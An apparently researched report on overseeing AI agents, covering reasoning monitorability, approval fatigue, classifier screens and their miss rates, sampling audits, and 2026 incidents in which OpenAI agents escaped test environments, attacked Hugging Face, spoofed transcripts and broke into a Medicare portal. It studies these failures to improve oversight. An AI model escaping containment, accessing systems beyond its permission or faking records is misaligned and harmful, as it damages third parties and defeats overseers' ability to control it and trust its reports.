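In 2025 OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of how well a monitor, typically a second model, can predict a model's behaviour from the reasoning it writes before acting. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and reading their reasoning worked much better than reading their actions alone. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers also co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

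More recent evidence suggests they were right to worry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor and that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) describes a further concern about Astra's "looped Transformer" design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

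For now, a deployer can use written reasoning for leads. The clerk should act on any mistake it reveals, but still has to check the payment if it reveals none. The deployer should also find out how much of the reasoning the clerk will see, since in OpenClaw, for example, the owner can hide it from the chat.

### Noticing a cue and interpreting it

Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant cue must be available to the overseer in time, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A log of 7,230 words may well contain the cue, but few people would detect it there.

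The biology lab had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong in the data. Spotting this takes seconds, but interpreting it requires some knowledge of how flies walk.

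The same plot can fail to show a different error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so when an agent passes data between them, every label can shift by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Studying the plot more closely wouldn't help, because it contains no sign of the mistake.

Passi and Singh recommend that agent developers show overseers the few cues that reveal a serious failure, instead of everything that happens. On the payments clerk's screen, those might be a new bank account or a missing order number. But somebody has to choose the cues beforehand, and an unexpected kind of error may not produce any of them.

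### Monitoring as signal detection

A cue that the clerk notices may still be ambiguous. A new account number can mean fraud, or just that the supplier has changed banks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore analyse the overseer's task in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence.

Stopping a wrong payment is a *hit*, and letting one through is a *miss*. Stopping a correct payment is a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity* is how well the clerk can tell wrong payments from correct ones, and the *threshold* is how suspicious a payment has to look before the clerk stops it. Two people can have the same sensitivity but different thresholds. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* gives the example of two listeners who hear equally well, but one reports a sound at the slightest hint and the other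 only when certain. The first gets more hits and more false alarms.

Suppose that 10 of the company's 240 payments in a day are wrong, and that the clerk mentally gives every payment a suspicion score. The scores of correct payments form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those of wrong payments form an equally wide curve around a higher value, *d′*, which measures the clerk's sensitivity. The clerk stops every payment that scores above the threshold *k*. Then:

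*hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)*

*false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)*

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a good record, which gives the clerk a sensitivity of 3, with a poor one, which gives a sensitivity of 1.

| Record | Threshold *k* | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments missed | Correct payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.72 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Poor, suspicious clerk | −0.28 | 9 | 1 | 140 |
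| Poor, moderate clerk | 0.50 | 7 | 3 | 71 |
| Poor, trusting clerk | 1.72 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

With the poor record, the clerk can catch nine of the ten errors only by also stopping 140 correct payments. About one stop in 17 is then justified, and a clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong will probably become more trusting and start to miss most of the errors. Telling the clerk to be more careful only moves the threshold for stopping a payment. To reduce both missed errors and wrongly stopped payments, the company has to improve the evidence or the clerk's ability to read it.

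The model is a simplification, since real suspicions needn't follow bell curves, but it explains why a company shouldn't judge a reviewer by the share of correct decisions. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, that share depends on both the reviewer's ability to tell cases apart and their level of caution. A clerk who approves all 240 payments is right 96 per cent of the time but catches none of the payments that should be stopped.

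The company can measure sensitivity by adding known errors to a batch of test payments and counting hits and false alarms. Running the test with and without showing the clerk the agent's written reasoning can also show whether the reasoning helps the clerk or merely makes wrong payments look convincing.

### When checking the outcome is enough

The most persuasive reply to the objection from opacity is that a reviewer doesn't need to understand the model if they can check the outcome independently. Accountants make this kind of check when they compare each ledger entry with the bank's statement. The company can match every payment on the statement to an order, a delivery note and the supplier's account number, however the agent arrived at the payment.

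This works only if the company has settled what counts as a correct payment and the agent cannot edit the orders or account numbers used for the comparison. The reviewer or the matching software also has to check line by line, because if the agent reads the supplier list one row off, every supplier gets another supplier's money, yet the day's total still agrees with the orders.

Reconciliation finds wrong payments, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had emailed one supplier's prices to another. A correct outcome also doesn't guarantee a sound method, as the fruit-fly task showed. People who will rely on the method again need to inspect it or test the agent on other data where they know the answer.

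An agent that decides whom to refuse is much harder to check. Suppose suppliers can ask for early payment, and the agent refuses 30 of 50 small suppliers but only 10 of 50 large ones. Langer and colleagues point out that people must choose a standard of fairness before they can detect unfairness. If the standard is equal refusal rates, the agent treats small suppliers unfairly. If the standard is the same answer for the same paperwork, and small suppliers more often forget the order number, its decisions may be fair. Two reviewers with the same complete record could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and neither could see the pattern in a single refusal.

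Wrong refusals also leave less evidence than wrong payments. A payment appears on a bank statement, but there is no record of what a refused supplier would have done with the money, or what a student would have said in a meeting that the agent declined. Unless the supplier or student complains, the reviewer may have little evidence except the agent's own explanation, which can sound reasonable even when the decision was wrong.

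The company can get better evidence by having a person decide a sample of requests without seeing the agent's answers, then comparing their decisions. Disagreements would show which decisions to examine, though the person may be wrong. The company could also ask some of the refused suppliers what happened next. Both checks take far more work than reconciling a payment, so a company that uses one agent to decide requests and reconcile payments should spend most of its reviewers' time on the refusals and leave the routine matching to software.

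## Scale and the limits of reviewing every action

One objection to reviewing every action is that agents take too many for any realistic number of people to check. This is true of the payments agent's calls as a whole, but a realistic number of people could check all of its payments.

### The review budget

The calculation needs three figures:

*review hours per day = actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60*

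Checking all 48,000 of a day's calls at 2 minutes each would take 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour shifts. Because the agent also works at weekends, the company would need about 280 people working five-day weeks. A single clerk checking every call in an eight-hour shift would have 0.6 seconds for each. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the ability.

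Checking only the 240 payments takes one clerk a full 8-hour shift. But the agent prepares 10 payments an hour day and night, so those prepared outside the shift must wait. A clerk who starts at nine finds 160 payments in the queue, receives another 80 during the day and, at 30 checks an hour, finishes exactly at five, with no time for lunch. A payment prepared just after five waits 16 hours, and a clerk who takes the weekend off finds 640 payments on Monday morning. In theory one clerk is enough, but a company that wants holidays and sick leave covered needs at least two.

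At this scale, a company therefore cannot review every action, but it can still review a selection, as long as the harm is concentrated in the actions it selects. If 10 payments a day are wrong, as in the earlier example, the other 38 of the day's 48 harmful calls are something else, such as an email that discloses a price, and the payments clerk never sees them. If the harm were spread evenly over all calls, the clerk would come across a harmful payment only about once every four days.

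Some evidence suggests that the actions most worth checking are few. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made using the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to do something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, the payments company would have 384 irreversible calls a day, which would take about 13 hours to check. But Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' wider systems, and almost half came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An agent that writes to suppliers all day would probably make a larger share of irreversible calls.

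### Why attention fails first

The budget assumes that the clerk checks the last payment as carefully as the first. People rarely do, for several reasons that need different remedies. Vigilance drops during long uneventful stretches, so shorter shifts may help. Automation bias can affect even alert reviewers, who need evidence that doesn't come from the system. Habitual approval, which software developers call approval fatigue, sets in when people have answered yes so often that they stop reading the question. The obvious remedy is to ask them less often.

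Automation bias occurs even when people's own safety is at stake. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in the column in The Straits Times, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. In a simulated emergency, students followed robots away from the fire exits.

Computer scientists knew about habitual approval long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises the older research: few users pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like boilerplate. The design of a warning makes a large difference, however. According to the same paper, agents make the problem worse because the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action at all. A payment to a new account looks the same whether or not someone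 has verified the account.

Anthropic, which has a product to promote, ran the largest experiment on approving agents' actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

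The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people working on a live database might be more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case the fall overstates the effect of fatigue.

A smaller randomised study had a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on the agent's actions at run time approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40 per cent). Each participant saw seven such actions, which probably made them less likely to approve out of habit than someone who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The payments clerk is closer to the second case, since most of what they see is harmless.

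Neither study measured someone who actually spends two minutes on each check. A clerk can approve a payment in two seconds, and a manager who looks only at the length of the queue will think the clerk is doing good work. Recording how long each check takes would reveal these rushed approvals.

### Approval in daily use

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But an approval rate indicates carelessness only if one also knows how many of the actions deserved refusal. A perfect reviewer of the payments agent's calls, for example, would approve 99.9 per cent of them, because only one in 1,000 does harm. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do push back on some questions, though they may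 reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it is dangerous.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

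Repeated approval is not reliable evidence that a user has come to trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that they may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that widens its agent's permissions because a clerk approved the last 500 payments may therefore be relying on approvals the clerk gave without thinking.

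People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. In this report's terms, they have moved from an approval gate to live monitoring.

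This is plausible, but the count of interruptions doesn't show how many errors people caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so the change of settings alone would cause some increase. On Anthropic's interface for other developers, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, perhaps because complex tasks have so many steps.

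*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. They rarely watched an agent live. They mostly reviewed its work afterwards, using shortcuts such as taking the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, accepting passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimming the output for anything odd. Several tended to trust the agent when the work was beyond their own expertise. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A company could budget enough hours for this kind of review and still get little protection from it.

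When a developer asks the agent to fix one mistake, it may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the usual practice good enough rather than perfect, and regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. One participant, however, approved every line of code for serious systems, because colleagues made decisions that depended on the participant knowing exactly how it worked. The study also found developers setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.

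Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, for which live monitoring is easier to skip. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the findings may apply less well to today's longer-running agents.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Software companies have unusually good records of what happens when machines produce more than people can review. Programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

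Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its former level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company filled most of the gap with software:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
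| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment as before. Their capacity for careful review seems to have been roughly fixed.

Quality apparently didn't collapse afterwards, although it should have if the simple version of the objection were right. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change was merged. He et al. read these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

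The result may mean that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or that many of the earlier human reviews never caught much. The measures may also be too coarse. He and colleagues point out that both rates miss unnoticed defects, incidents, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of changes that people undo can fall simply because the total number of changes grows. A more lenient review process will also merge more, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality.

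I think the finding refutes the claim that less human review quickly leads to visible failure. It is less reassuring for the payments company, because a software company tests its code before release and can usually undo a bad change, but no one can take back an email that a supplier has read.

Data from public projects are mixed on how much people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI are closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares 224 organisations and finds that human review was typically 8 percentage points less common for AI pull requests than for others, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that developers merge agents' pull requests faster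 than human ones, but comment more on those from four of the five agents it examined. The faster merging may just mean that people give agents simpler tasks.

### A second model as reviewer

The main reply to the objection that people can't review every action is to have software review them first. A second model, or a classifier built from one, checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Software doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent.

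According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the screening starts with fixed rules that let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Everything else goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and can allow the action.

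When the system blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. It does most of its work in a *sandbox*, an environment with limited access to files and the internet, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases, so only three actions reached a person. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

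The developers also publish error rates. Anthropic's two stages together missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. They missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overstepping.

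In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change history. The payments agent could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "sort this supplier out today" and the agent took it as permission to pay a disputed invoice.

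### What the error rates mean at scale

Even a small error rate produces many errors when a screen checks 48,000 calls a day. If the screen catches 90 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it flags about 43 of the company's 48 harmful calls each day and misses about 5. It also flags about 480 of the 47,952 harmless calls. That makes about 523 flags a day, of which only about one in 12 is for a harmful call.

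Checking the flags takes about 17 hours, which is far less than 1,600 but still more than two full shifts. Flags arrive at about 22 an hour, so someone has to be on duty at all times and will spend 44 minutes of each hour checking them.

The table also applies the miss and false-flag rates of Anthropic's classifier to the payments agent. This is only an illustration, because both rates come from coding tasks, and each is based on a different set of cases.

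| Screen | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Flags a day | Real ones | Hours to check | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 523 | 43 | 17 | 5 |
| Anthropic, first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 4,121 | 45 | 137 | 3 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 232 | 40 | 8 | 8 |

The second stage saves about 130 hours of checking a day but lets through five more harmful calls. A company using only the first stage would therefore spend about 26 hours of human work on each additional harmful call it caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the call would do, and the answer will differ between a duplicated email and a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger.

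Developers have a practical reason to accept more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI explains in a post about its automated code reviewer that it made this choice because users bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

The usefulness of the flags depends as much on the base rate, the share of calls that are harmful, as on the screen. If the agent improved until only one call in 10,000 was harmful, the screen in the example would still raise 484 flags a day, but only four of the flagged calls would be harmful. The reviewer would then open more than 100 harmless calls for each harmful one, and could slip back into habitual approval even though the agent and the screen were both working well. A company whose agent improves should expect to retune its screen.

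A careless reviewer can also approve harmful calls that the screen has flagged. If the clerk stops 80 per cent of the harmful calls that the screen flags, the two together stop 35 of the 48. If the clerk does no better than Anthropic's testers, they stop 6. This is an argument for blocking flagged calls by default and having the agent try something else, as both developers do, instead of asking a person to confirm each one. But this blocks harmless calls too, so someone still needs to notice when the screen has blocked a correct payment to a supplier.

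*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes some users who keep the automated screen for routine work but return to manual approval where a mistake would be serious. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Engineers at two other firms check the agent's messages to other people before they are sent. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, but the division of labour makes sense because a person can review a few calls carefully if software handles the rest.

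### Shared blind spots and checking the checker

A second reviewer helps much less if it overlooks the same things as the first. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful calls and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent, or about one harmful call every two days at the payments company. If they miss the same calls, they still miss five a day, and the second reviewer only adds false alarms.

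When both reviewers come from the same model family, their errors are likely to overlap because they have learned from much the same data. If the agent mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one, another model from that family may well do the same. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. Such agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the agents would have made different mistakes.

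Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether people and software miss the same dangerous commands. Of 1,053 such commands, the classifier let through 116 and blocked 937. The testers stopped 6 of those it let through, or about 5 per cent, and 137 of those it blocked, or about 15 per cent. So the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will catch whatever the software misses.

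A simple rule can be a better second check than another model because it fails for different reasons. Software that matches account numbers will catch a wrong number no matter how convincing the invoice looks. But it can't judge whether an email is misleading, so the company still needs a model or a person for that.

Somebody also has to check the screen itself, and its record of blocks and approvals is a poor guide to whether its decisions are correct. Vorwerck reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto included a blocked action, which she presents as evidence that the screen is useful. But some of those blocks may have been wrong, and the figure leaves out everything the screen let through. Similarly, OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of the requests it receives, which shows that it seldom interrupts but not whether it approves the right requests.

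Comparisons from real use are also hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated screening. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

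Tests by outsiders are more convincing. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its classifier in response. Apollo then retested the classifier with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But results depend heavily on the choice of cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the miss rate was several times higher than in Anthropic's own test.

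The payments company therefore needs figures for its own agent. Harmful calls that the screen misses are hard to find by reading the unflagged calls, because only about one in 10,000 of those is harmful. Testing the screen with planted errors, as with the clerk, is quicker. The company should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the agent or the screening model, since either change can alter the error rates. Someone outside the team that tunes the screen should choose the planted errors, or the test will contain only mistakes the team has already thought of.

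The company also has to decide what happens when the screen stops working. It can't call in 200 reviewers at short notice. If one clerk takes over, the agent has to slow from its usual 2,000 calls an hour to 30. If nobody is on duty, the agent has to stop.

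## What review after the fact can still repair

Even a good screen lets some harmful calls through, and they take effect without anyone looking at them. Review after the fact gives the company a chance to find them and repair what it still can.

### Later errors, reversible harm and slow drift

Suppose the payments agent has started booking some invoices under the wrong tax code. An auditor who spots one of these entries can change the agent's instructions to stop the error, then search the ledger for the others. Fixing 120 entries at two minutes each would take four hours. This is best done before the company files its tax return, because afterwards someone has to amend the return as well.

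Suppose the agent has been attaching one supplier's price list to emails it sends to other suppliers. The auditor can stop this error too, but the suppliers have read the prices, and the company can do little except apologise. As with rollback, the repair depends on how long an action stays reversible, so a company should review each kind of action often enough to catch errors while they can still be reversed. A monthly audit is soon enough to correct a tax code on a quarterly return, but reviewing emails after they are sent, however often, can't undo the disclosure of a price list.

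Review can also reveal drift that live monitoring would miss. Suppose about five of the agent's 240 daily payments, or 2 per cent, are normally for invoices with a small difference in price. If the share creeps up to 2.5 per cent, the daily number rises to six. Nobody would notice, since the number normally varies by about two from day to day. But over a 30-day month it rises from 144 to 180, an increase of 36, which is three times the normal monthly variation of about 12. The auditor should compare each month with a fixed reference month, because slow drift changes the number little from one month to the next.

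### How often an error must recur before a sample finds it

Software can easily count differences in price, but people can find many errors only by reading the calls. The payments company can't afford to have people read all 48,000 daily calls, so they check a random 2 per cent. Checking those 960 calls at 2 minutes each takes 32 hours, which occupies four people every day, including weekends.

If the sample contains a share *s* of all calls, and reviewers recognise a share *r* of the errors they see, then for an error that occurs *n* times:

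*chance of finding it at least once = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ*

With a 2 per cent sample and perfect reviewers, an error must occur 114 times before there is a 90 per cent chance that they have found one instance. If the reviewers notice only 70 per cent of the errors they see, it must occur 164 times. The delay depends on how common the error is:

| The error occurs | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who notice 70% |
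|---|---|---|
| 100 times a day | 2 days | 2 days |
| 10 times a day | 12 days | 17 days |
| Once a day | 16 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Once a week | Over 2 years | Over 3 years |

An error that happens only once has at most a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common errors, but it will probably miss a rare disaster.

The company would need 41 reviewers instead of four to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the ten-a-day error within a day, because they would have to review 21 per cent of all calls. It would do better to have the four reviewers check all 240 payments and spread their remaining 720 checks over the other calls. They would then see a faulty payment on the day it happened, but an error elsewhere would have to occur 152 times instead of 114 to have a 90 per cent chance of being found. Since a wrong payment usually costs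 more than a wrong database lookup, this is probably a good trade.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. If reviewers sample whole trajectories and all ten of a day's errors fall within one trajectory, the chance of catching any of them that day is 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the errors are scattered. But reviewers who sample single calls can miss an error that shows only when two calls are compared. For example, a payment against order 4417 looks correct until the reviewer opens the invoice, which cites order 4471. Checks that need this context may well take longer than 2 minutes.

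But one instance is often enough for a reviewer to understand an error, and software can then search the entire log for others like it.

### Harm that builds up over many actions

The research-group leader's secretary agent is a harder case for review, because each meeting it declines is defensible to decline, but together the refusals shut out students. Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. *Proximal* reasons are close to a particular action, such as a calendar clash. *Distal* reasons are broader plans, values and commitments, such as the group leader's commitment to mentoring. They give the example of a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields correctly but does not follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. They think people who review individual actions tend to judge them by proximal reasons.

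Whether the pattern always appears too late, as they argue, depends on how soon somebody looks for it. Suppose students make 20 requests a week and the agent declines 70 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else's. Software counts the refusals in each batch of ten student requests and alerts the group leader if there are six or more. If the agent treated students like everyone else, about 5 per cent of batches would set off a false alarm. At a refusal rate of 70 per cent, about 85 per cent of batches set off the alert. She would probably find out by the middle of the first week, when the agent had turned away about seven requests, and could still offer most of those students another time.

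So a reviewer can detect a pattern while it is still going on, but weaker patterns take much longer to detect. If the agent declined 40 per cent of student requests instead of 70, she would need about 160 requests, or eight weeks, for a similarly reliable result, which is too long for a student whose thesis is due next month.

The calculation also assumes that somebody told the software to count students separately, and the objection is more convincing on this point. Baum and colleagues argue that reactive oversight can't supply the commitments needed to judge a trajectory, and that these have to be in place before the agent starts. Counting every category of people instead would be a poor substitute. If the software tracked 20 categories, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the group leader would get one false alarm per round on average and might soon ignore every alarm.

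However, people often discover what they care about only when something violates it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and use inspection to reveal commitments that the principal never wrote down. The group leader may not have thought of mentoring as a rule for her agent until she saw a week of refusals. The refused students know about the problem before she does, so each refusal could include a way to reach her directly. They could then complain even if nobody had chosen the right category beforehand.

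Baum and colleagues also imagine the secretary agent forwarding an unpublished manuscript. Each recipient is a peer with a good reason to ask for it, but after half a dozen forwards, the confidential work has circulated far more widely than the group leader would allow. Recipients are easy to count, but she can't recall the copies, so a weekly count would only show her how many people have the manuscript. To protect it, the software has to block the next forward once the count reaches a limit.

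None of this works unless the record lets someone view many actions together. Baum and colleagues require this of the system and add that a person must be able to cope with the result. A million machine-readable justifications would fail the requirement if nobody could read them, even if all of them were correct.

### How long discovery took at OpenAI

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how these delays can add up. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and concluded on 20 July that it was probably related to the attack, a week after the attack had ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a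 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for the exposed credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Seven per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so a reviewer who relies on transcripts needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

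OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

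In this case, review repaired a fault without correcting the behaviour behind it. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know at the time how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Reviewing more of the logs would not have helped much, because people had already seen the important signs.

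METR wants companies to investigate the root causes of their worst incidents, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such an investigation takes far more work than blocking one route, so it makes sense only for serious or recurring failures.

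The second incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

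| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI notified the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. People reading a random 2 per cent of those runs would have had a one in 50 chance of seeing this one. OpenAI instead used its own models to do much of the reading. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the models were working through about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that the company had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. Few deployers could pay for such a review, but most have less data to review.

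Knowing what to look for also helps. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, its head of safeguards told the same inquiry (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). A company that uses agents can run a similar search on a smaller scale whenever it hears of an incident elsewhere.

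More than a third of the 88 days passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying that it took time to notify the agency because it was "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the inquiry that it is better to inform those affected even with partial information. OpenAI had emailed the agency at a public address for security tips, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later during a daily check. Kwon agreed that without the email, the breach might never have come to light.

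The review couldn't undo the copying of the data, but it led the agency to close a weakness that someone else might have used. The agency could have closed it a month sooner if OpenAI had written as soon as it knew. A payments company can avoid part of a similar delay by deciding beforehand whom to tell, how, and within how many hours. An early warning may be the only useful help it can still give a supplier whose prices have leaked.

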